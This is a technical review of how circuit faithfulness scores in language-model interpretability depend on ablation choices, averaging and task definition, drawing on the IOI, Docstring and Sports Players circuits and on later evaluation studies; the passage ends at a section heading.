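# Circuit faithfulness in language models: average scores, single prompts and complex tasks

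## Circuits, tasks and the faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Researchers who apply it to language models often look for circuits. A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces the model's behaviour on one task. To test this claim, they disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result is the circuit's faithfulness score, where 1 (or 100%) means the circuit matches the whole model on the chosen measure.

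In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) questioned how much faithfulness scores show. Their objections concern how researchers define a task, search for a circuit and compute its score.

### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. The models in this literature are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. In each layer, two kinds of component read the residual stream and add their outputs to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position.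 After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

Because components only add to the stream, the input to any component is the sum of what all the earlier ones wrote. Researchers can therefore represent the model as a graph in which the nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The count is so high partly because each head takes three separate inputs. Researchers can also use single neurons as nodes to get a finer graph, but heads and MLPs are the usual choice.

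A circuit is a subset of these edges. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) formally defines a circuit as any set of edges that connects the input to the output. Whether a given circuit is responsible for the model's behavior on a task is a separate question that needs an experiment.

### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit, which performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects, and filled the slots at random to make as many prompts as they needed.

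Shi and colleagues define a task as a dataset of prompts with correct answers, together with a measure of success. The idea behind the dataset is not formally defined. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task is a concept people have, like "addition", and that the dataset stands in for it.

The measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

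The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes carry out the main algorithm:

1. Duplicate token heads notice, at the second "John", that this name has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

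Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repeated name in another way. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer. Backup name mover heads contribute little until the ordinary name movers are disabled, and then they take over their function. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

### Testing the circuit

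Researchers disable the rest of the model by ablation, which means replacing an internal activation (the output that a component computes on a given prompt) with another value to remove the information it carries. The crudest replacement is zero. But later components may depend on the usual, non-zero level of that output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many prompts. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average no longer identifies John or Mary but still carries the information that a name belongs in that place.

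Resample ablation, the other common method, uses the component's value on a single corrupted prompt, which is a near copy of the clean prompt under study, changed so that the original answer no longer follows. Hanna and colleagues replaced the second "John" with a third name, which left "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, replaced it with "Mary" instead, so that the right answer became "John".

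With the Tigges version of the corrupted prompt, the test of a circuit runs as follows.

1. Run the full model on the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and store the output of every component.
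3. Run the clean prompt again, but on every edge outside the circuit send the stored output from step 2 in place of the current one.
4. Record the logit difference again, still as "Mary" minus "John", and compare it with the one from step 1.

In symbols, if $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ during step 3 and $z'_u$ its stored output from step 2, then node $v$ receives

$$\sum_{u} \left[ i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \right]$$

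where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. A head inside the circuit need not produce its ordinary clean output here, since some of what it reads now comes from the corrupted run. As circuits often hold less than 5% of the edges, most of the model is working from the wrong sentence. If "Mary" still wins by the usual margin, the few clean edges must carry what the model needs to tell the two sentences apart.

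To turn the comparison into a score, researchers need to fix what counts as nothing and what counts as everything. The formula in Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, is a common choice:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every edge is ablated. With resample ablation, running the empty circuit is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. A score of 0 means that the circuit's logit difference matches the empty circuit's, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model's.

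The score depends on the baseline as well as on the circuit. In a made-up example, $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −4 for the empty circuit ($m(\varnothing) = -4$), where a positive value means that "Mary" is more likely than "John". The circuit's score is (3 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.875. With a third name in the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit might instead make "Mary" and "John" equally likely, so that $m(\varnothing) = 0$. If the circuit still came out at 3, its score would be 3 / 4, or 0.75.

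Wang and colleagues used no baseline. Their circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. Later work usually quotes the ratio of the two, 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found this number highly sensitive to the choice of ablation.

The score can be above 1 or below 0. With the first set of numbers, a circuit that preferred "Mary" by 5 would score 9 / 8, or 1.125, meaning it does the task better than the full model. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. A circuit that preferred "John" by 5 would score −0.125, which is worse than having no circuit. Rai and colleagues found a negative score in practice: a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.17 when they tested it on recalling which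 object a prompt had placed in which box.

Whether a score of 1.125 is better than 1 depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues argue that the literature has used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers want to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, so a higher score is better. Others want to describe what the model actually does, including its mistakes and uncertainty, so any distance from 1 is an error. The benchmark therefore reports two numbers, each computed over circuits of many sizes. One increases with the circuits' scores, and the other measures how far those scores are from 1 in either direction. The second number is the one needed to support a claim that a circuit explains a model.

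A circuit with a perfect faithfulness score can still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each would be fully faithful alone, but describing only one would miss half of the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit and model mostly did when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. Most later studies report only faithfulness because testing completeness takes a lot of computation.

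### How algorithms find circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, starting at the output and tracing back to the heads that influenced it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the tracing with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input, removing one edge at a time and measuring the KL divergence between the full model and what remains. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another; 0 means they are identical.) If the average divergence over the dataset rises by less than a set threshold, the edge stays out. On the "greater-than" task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges,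 all of which earlier manual work had also identified.

Each of those trials needs a fresh run of the model, which becomes slow as models grow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the trials with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from $u$ to $v$ and one pair of clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \nabla_v L$$

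The first factor is how much the signal on the edge would change under ablation. The second is the slope of the loss $L$ (the success measure with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of $v$. Their product predicts how much the ablation would raise the loss, assuming the slope stays constant throughout the change. Scoring all the edges together takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the model.

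The slope often changes. If it is flat at the clean prompt and steep a little further on, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, usually five, and averages the slope over them.

Both methods remain approximations. On one small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's estimates and the true effects of ablation ($R^2 = 0.27$), although EAP still did better than ACDC overall at recovering circuits found by hand. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the logit difference was used to score edges, while circuits built from true ablation effects soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG was still the best method on average in a later comparison by Mueller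 and colleagues, and much recent work uses it.

The step after scoring matters most for the dispute about faithfulness. In the common method Rai and colleagues describe, the algorithm scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the dataset, ranks the edges by their averages, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches some target, generally a faithfulness of at least 80%. Researchers have a good reason to average. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), earlier studies often probed one prompt at a time and learned little about how a model handles a task as a whole.

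But averaging can hide edges that matter. Wu and colleagues average the signed scores, then rank the edges by absolute value. An edge that scores +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half therefore averages zero and drops out of the circuit, though it matters on every prompt. An edge that is vital to one prompt in fifty may drop out too. As Rai and colleagues stress, the method also doesn't check whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way before returning a single circuit.

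The algorithm picks a circuit for its average importance, and researchers then judge it by its average performance. Wang and colleagues' 87% compares two means over the whole IOI dataset, and Shi and colleagues define faithfulness as an expectation over the task's prompts. A high score can therefore result from a close match on every prompt or from large misses in both directions that cancel out.

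### Three objections from Sharkey and colleagues

Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit discovery as a pipeline in which researchers define a task, divide the network into nodes and edges, find the subgraph that matters, work out what each part does, and validate the result. Three of the faults they list concern tasks and faithfulness.

One problem is that people define the tasks. Researchers start from a concept such as indirect object identification (IOI), write prompts that fit it, and look for the part of the model that handles them. The model may not treat those prompts as one kind of problem. As evidence, Sharkey and colleagues cite the large spread between prompts that Miller and colleagues measured. They conclude that a circuit approximates the average case well but does poorly on "any individual data point". This is a stronger claim than the one Miller and colleagues made, which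 was that the IOI circuit fails on many single prompts, not all. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that it might be better to learn the division into tasks from the model than to impose one on it.

Another fault they identify is that researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so their successes give a misleading idea of how hard an arbitrary task would be. They call this "Streetlight Interpretability", after the old joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The researchers concerned are open about how they chose their tasks. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Hanna and colleagues kept to simple tasks that GPT-2 small could do, and Tigges and colleagues gave much the same reason for their choice.

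Wang and colleagues defend narrow, detailed studies of this kind by comparing them to biologists' work on model organisms, which teaches lessons beyond the one species. A model also has to be able to do a task before anyone can look for the circuit behind it, which rules out hard tasks in small models. The method also needs matched clean and corrupted prompts, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes are feasible for templated tasks like IOI but much harder to construct for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. These are fair reasons for starting with easy tasks, but they do not show that the results carry over to other tasks.

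The remaining objection is headed "Circuit faithfulness is low". Sharkey and colleagues report that some simple early circuits were unfaithful. Citing Miller and colleagues, they add that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the model and are misleading for "several complex end-to-end circuits". They do not define that phrase, which is easy to misread.

An end-to-end circuit runs from the input tokens to the output logits, so it offers an account of the whole computation rather than a single step, such as how a model represents the position of a name. Miller and colleagues use the term in this sense when they describe circuit analysis as the search for the "full end-to-end learned algorithm" behind some narrow behaviour. The IOI circuit is end-to-end, but it explains only the attention heads along the path. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they traced and tested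 the circuit, although in early trials the model could not do the task once they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.

An end-to-end circuit can therefore belong to a very easy task. Miller and colleagues re-examined the IOI circuit, a circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function, and one for recalling facts about athletes. The IOI and Python tasks are the sort of clearly defined behaviour that the streetlight objection is about. Any complexity in these circuits comes from their many interacting parts, not from the difficulty of the tasks. Miller and colleagues showed that the faithfulness scores are unstable, not simply low, since some ways of testing the IOI circuit put its score well above 100%. Whether faithfulness falls as tasks get harder is a separate question that requires experiments on harder tasks.

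## How the way of testing changes the score

Wang and colleagues' 87% score for the IOI circuit comes from one particular test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when designing such a test. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices, which makes the published scores hard to compare. They then tested three published circuits in several ways each to see how much the choices matter.

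### Six choices

1. Granularity is how finely researchers divide the model. Besides the usual heads and MLPs, some studies use whole layers, single neurons or smaller units still. A finer division lets a circuit leave out more of the model.
2. The component type can be a node, an edge or a branch. Ablating a node changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes it for one reader only. A branch is a complete path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing branches is often impractical.
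3. The replacement value can be zero, a mean or an activation from a corrupted prompt. Some researchers instead add random noise to the input and use the activations that result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a further option, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant harms the model least. Noise, like zeros, can push later components into states that they would not meet in normal use. Means and corrupted activations do so less, but they remove only the information that varies between prompts.
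4. Token positions matter when a circuit includes a head at some positions only, as the IOI circuit includes the duplicate token heads at the second "John". Researchers can hold the circuit to those positions or ignore them and treat every position alike.
5. The direction of the test is either destructive or restorative. Researchers can run the clean prompt and overwrite some activations, or run the corrupted prompt and put some clean activations back.
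6. The set that researchers change can be the circuit itself or everything outside it.

The expected result for a good circuit depends on both the direction and the set. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, while ablating everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring clean activations inside the circuit should recover the behaviour, while restoring them everywhere else should not.

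Two of these tests check whether the circuit is enough on its own. In one, researchers restore the circuit's heads during a corrupted run, and the clean signal leaves those heads along all their connections, including ones that the circuit omits. The other test is stricter because researchers run the clean prompt and ablate every edge outside the circuit, so the clean signal can travel only along the circuit's edges.

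Researchers also have to choose a measure of success, such as the logit difference, the KL divergence or the share of correct answers.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Each head in the circuit therefore kept all its connections to the other heads in the circuit. For example, the previous token heads could still send their output directly to the name movers, although the circuit has no such connection.

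Miller and colleagues ablated those extra edges too, which tests the circuit as Wang and colleagues drew it. The typical score rose to nearly 150%. So the circuit alone gives "Mary" a much wider margin than GPT-2 small does, and the extra edges had, on balance, reduced that margin.

Miller and colleagues got lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads, not edges. Scores also fell consistently when they ignored token positions. Across all the combinations they tried, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. They point out that results like these would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

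The score also depends on how many prompts a mean ablation averages over. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score kept rising as they used more. A mean over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in them, which may push the model towards a particular wrong name.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. The 87% is a ratio of two averages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both averages are 3, so the score is 100%. But the ratios for the individual prompts are 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Averaging the ratios also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

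A test that ablates only whole nodes can also give an incomplete circuit too high a score. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) studied a copying task in five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence of random tokens and must continue it correctly when the sequence starts again. They ran ACDC on five sets of prompts that differed in how common the tokens were, and kept only the edges it found for all five.

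When only those shared edges carried clean signals, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When the same heads and MLPs kept all their outgoing connections, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The gap between the two tests grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. The edge test gave a lower score than the node test here, but a higher one on IOI. In both cases, the node test measured a larger circuit than the researchers had described.

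### The Docstring and Sports Players circuits

The Docstring circuit is part of a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt contains a Python function and the start of its documentation, and the model has to name the next argument. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, warned that their circuit "only recovers up to half of the model performance". They tested it by resampling whole heads and counting how often the model ranked the correct name first.

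Miller and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the combination of testing choices. Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit much less if they had resampled edges instead of heads, and more if they had mean-ablated the same edges.

Restricting the docstring circuit to its stated token positions also produced low scores, which suggests that much of its computation happens at other positions. For the IOI circuit, by contrast, ignoring positions lowered the score. The docstring result depends partly on how Miller and colleagues interpreted the original description. According to the *Docstring official* page in the documentation of AutoCircuit, their software library, Heimersheim and Janiak left some positions unspecified, and in those cases the code includes every position in a stretch of the prompt.

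Mean ablation is sometimes the harsher test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) presents a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on a more concentrated circuit. Its tests replace ablated activations with ones from corrupted prompts. When the researchers used means instead, their Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The researchers suggest that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement value as more edges are ablated. In models without the extra training, the circuits that still scored well when the replacement value changed generally kept most of the graph.

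The third circuit, Sports Players, comes from 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The score is the share of prompts on which the correct sport gets the highest logit of the three. Each corrupted prompt replaces the clean prompt's athlete with one who plays a different sport.

The score depends greatly on whether researchers replace activations with their means or resample them. If they replace every activation in the model with its mean, the model picks the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. If they resample every activation, the model is never right, because it now has the information for the other athlete's sport. The circuit scored far above 0% under mean ablation but 0% under resampling.

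Despite that 0%, the circuit may still contain information about the athlete, since a strong signal for the wrong sport could have outweighed a weaker one for the right sport. Nanda and colleagues were looking for the place where the model recalls the fact, not for the whole path to the answer. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit, performance collapsed with either replacement value, which supports the original claim about where the recall happens.

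A single score for any of these three circuits can therefore be misleading, as Sharkey and colleagues warned. Miller and colleagues varied the test, not the difficulty of the task, so their results don't show whether scores fall as tasks become more complex.

### A model whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it is hard to tell which test is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". Given the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

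The model has two layers, and only one MLP and one attention head contribute to the output. The MLP, in the first layer, marks which tokens are "x". The head, in the second layer, averages those marks over all positions up to the current one. This requires information about the order of the positions, which the head receives along an edge directly from the input.

Whether that edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

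- Under resample ablation, the edge carries the signal from another input of the same length, such as z, w, w, y, x. The tokens are different, but the first position is still first and the second is still second. The head uses only the positions from this edge, so the output doesn't change, and the edge can be left out of the circuit.
- Under zero ablation, the edge carries nothing. The head loses the order of the positions and can no longer average over the right tokens, so the edge has to be in the circuit.

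Conmy and colleagues had used this model to evaluate ACDC and two other search algorithms. They treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct, but all three algorithms searched using resampling or an approximation of it. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead treated the resampling circuit as correct and adapted the two node-based algorithms to score edges. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

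Miller and colleagues conclude from this that "the ablation partly determines the task". Researchers have to decide whether working out the positions is part of computing the proportion. They face a similar decision for IOI. With Wang and colleagues' averages, the circuit only has to choose which name comes next, but with zeros it would also have to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

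X-Proportion is convincing evidence for this conclusion when the choice is between zero ablation and resampling. The model's algorithm is known, and one circuit covers more of it than the other, so the two circuits are not rival accounts of how the model works.

The conclusion is less convincing for some of the other choices. Means and resampling both preserve what the prompts have in common, yet they gave very different results on Sports Players. Resampling arguably gives the circuit the harder task of outweighing evidence for a wrong sport, which isn't the task that anyone wanted to explain. Averaging over 100 prompts instead of seven should give a better estimate of the same mean, which doesn't seem to define a new task. For edges and token positions, Miller and colleagues themselves think there is a right choice. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test edges,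 and those who specify positions should test at those positions.

The choice of ablation also affects which circuits a search finds. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that it was much easier to get good scores by swapping in activations from another prompt, but calls the resulting circuits "qualitatively unsatisfying". Mean ablation produced much more complete circuits. A possible reason, suggested by X-Proportion, is that an activation from a closely matched prompt carries everything the two prompts share, so a circuit can leave out the parts that compute that shared information and still score well.

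Some results change little with the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. The paper's own method, which accounts for what happens when other heads are already ablated, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, means, resampling and random noise. The experiment measures how well a method finds backup heads, not how faithful a circuit is, but it suggests that better methods can remove some of the sensitivity to the replacement value.

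### When the score favours the worse circuit

An unstable score could still be useful if it was reliably higher for the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* Four of the tasks (IOI, greater-than, Docstring and acronym completion) have published circuits in trained language models. The other ten use small models that other researchers built to contain a known circuit.

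They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger one would normally reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Each circuit received two measurements:

- The faithfulness score $F_a$ is the average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The subscript $a$ stands for the ablation, which is resampling, means or zeros.
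- The behaviour score $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, mistakes included, on 100 other prompts. Geng and colleagues always measured it under resampling, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt. For greater-than, they counted any later year as correct.

The worse circuit, $W$, is the one with the lower $Q$, and the better one is $B$. The faithfulness score misranks the pair when

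$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F_a(W) > F_a(B).$$

The ten known circuits measured as a check on $Q$ all agreed with their models at least 97% of the time. The published IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small 99% of the time, so choosing the right name is a much easier test for it than matching the size of the logit difference. The Docstring circuit agreed with its model only 34% of the time, which fits the warning from Heimersheim and Janiak.

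In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues altered each known or published circuit by swapping some of its components for others. When they compared the altered circuits with one another under resampling, misranking occurred on all 14 tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%. On the greater-than task, the rate was 4.4% under resampling but 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

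They then ran four search algorithms 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each one returned. The fourth, Edge-SP, learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. The table shows the share of pairs that the faithfulness score misranked on the four tasks with published circuits.

| Search algorithm | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
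| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

EAP-IG misranked 46.2% of the pairs, not much better than the roughly 50% expected by chance. Using the logit difference instead of the KL divergence hardly helped. Under resampling, the pooled rate for all four algorithms was 16.4% with the logit difference and 18.0% with the KL divergence.

However, most of these mistakes were between circuits with similar scores. Under resampling, the median gap in $Q$ between the circuits in a misranked pair was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of five points or more. EAP-IG's circuits for greater-than averaged 99.7% on $Q$, so there was almost no difference between them to rank. The misranking rates therefore partly reflect how similar the circuits were.

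The increase in disagreement from 24.4% to 46.2% also needs careful interpretation, because $Q$ itself uses resampling, which puts a faithfulness score based on means at a disadvantage. If Miller and colleagues are right that the ablation partly defines the task, some of the extra disagreement is expected because the two measurements involve different tasks. This doesn't apply to the 24.4%, where both measurements used resampling, but even there one score compares whole probability distributions and the other compares only answers. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the real mechanism, so the "better" circuit in a pair is better at reproducing behaviour but may not be a truer explanation.

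They attribute the misranking to "context distortion". The components inside a circuit still run during a test, but some of their inputs come from replaced activations, which may disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap in $Q$ of at least half a point. They then restored the normal signals on some of the connections outside the circuits.

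In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such change made the faithfulness score favour the better circuit, both on the prompts used to find the change and on the separate set. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong rankings, but weaker evidence about which signals matter, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 selections per pair and ran no matched random controls. Researchers also cannot simply adopt the restored version as a better test, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

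## What an average score hides about single prompts

Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on each of four prompts, and a circuit's is 8, 1, 6 and 1. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness score is 100%, although it doesn't match the model on any prompt.

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Single-prompt score | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 200% | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 3 |
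| 3 | 4 | 6 | 150% | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% | 3 |

The average absolute error is 3, which is 75% of the model's logit difference. The average score doesn't show this because the circuit overshoots by a total of 6 on prompts 1 and 3 and undershoots by a total of 6 on prompts 2 and 4, so the errors cancel out.

Averaging the single-prompt scores instead of dividing one average by another does not solve the problem. If $m_i$ is the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ is the circuit's, then the ratio of averages is

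$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{c_i}{m_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

So the ratio of averages is an average of single-prompt scores that gives more weight to prompts where the model's logit difference is large. The average of ratios gives every prompt the same weight. In the example the weights are equal, and both formulas give 100%. If the model's logit difference on prompt 1 were 1 instead of 4, the ratio of averages would be 16/13, or 123%. The average of ratios would be 250%, because prompt 1 alone would score 800%. With either formula, high and low scores can offset each other. The same is true of the number Mueller and colleagues use to penalise any distance from 1, since they measure that distance after averaging over the prompts.

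The KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel out. But its average can still hide rare failures. If the divergence is 0.1 on 99 prompts and 10 on the last one, the average is only about 0.2.

### Single-prompt scores on IOI

Miller and colleagues measured how much the IOI circuit's score varies from prompt to prompt, using a test close to Wang and colleagues' original. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, was as much as 50 percentage points. Several outliers had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

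Scores were also consistently higher when the giver's name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than when it came second, as in prompts that begin "When Mary and John". The docstring circuit's results also varied a lot between prompts when Miller and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer.

They concluded that the IOI circuit does its task "faithfully on average, but not for many single data points". The share of GPT-2 small's margin that the circuit reproduced varied between prompts, though the model itself nearly always prefers the right name. The circuit could still match the model well on many prompts. If the middle half of the scores ran from 75% to 125%, for example, half of all prompts would be within 25 points of a perfect match.

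Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, they say, the components may have been chosen partly because they balance very high scores against very low ones. A researcher could do this unintentionally by adding components until the average looks right, because a component that overshoots on some prompts can offset a shortfall on others. The spread alone does not prove that this happened with IOI, since a circuit that lacks something a few prompts need would also have uneven scores.

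The interquartile range is better evidence than the outliers. Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a model's logit or probability difference when it is close to zero, and a few such prompts barely affect the interquartile range. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for a separate circuit for each prompt, reports that the normalised score was also unreliable outside IOI, on single questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

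### Whether statistical tests notice errors that cancel

Shi and colleagues designed several hypothesis tests for circuits. Their equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on each prompt, so it might seem to guard against cancellation. For a prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $\Delta(x, y)$ be the circuit's task score minus the model's. The hypothesis under test is

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

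Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so an equivalent circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.

The circuit in the four-prompt example beats the model on exactly half of the prompts, so it would pass the test even if the same pattern continued over thousands of prompts. It would also pass if its logit difference on prompt 1 were 800 instead of 8, because the test counts only whether the circuit or the model did better. But a circuit that scored 3.99 on every prompt would never beat the model and would fail with enough prompts, although it would be almost perfect. The test can detect errors that mostly go in one direction, but not large errors that are split evenly between the two directions.

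The errors were far from balanced. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7%, and the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence in a two-layer transformer, on 3%. All four failed the test. A pass would have been weak evidence in a circuit's favour, because the test assumes equivalence until the data contradict it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

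The sufficiency test counts errors that would cancel in an average score, because it squares the difference between the circuit's score and the model's on each prompt before averaging. In the four-prompt example, the squared errors are 16, 9, 4 and 9, so the average is 9.5, compared with 0 for a perfect circuit. But the test then compares this average with those of 100 random circuits, and the candidate only has to do better than most of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This is good evidence that the researchers did not find them by luck, but it doesn't limit how much a circuit's score can differ from the model's on a given prompt.

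The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining components' scores are statistically related to the full model's scores across prompts. They should not be if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues found that only the induction circuit passed. The IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits failed, which suggests that each leaves out something that affects how well the model does on particular prompts. The test does not measure how much the relationship matters.

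Shi and colleagues also tested for unnecessary edges. They removed one edge at a time and averaged the absolute change in score, so an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still counts as important. They compared each change with the effect of removing an edge from a random path they had added to the circuit. The IOI and greater-than circuits both contained edges that mattered no more than these random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

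### The worst prompts

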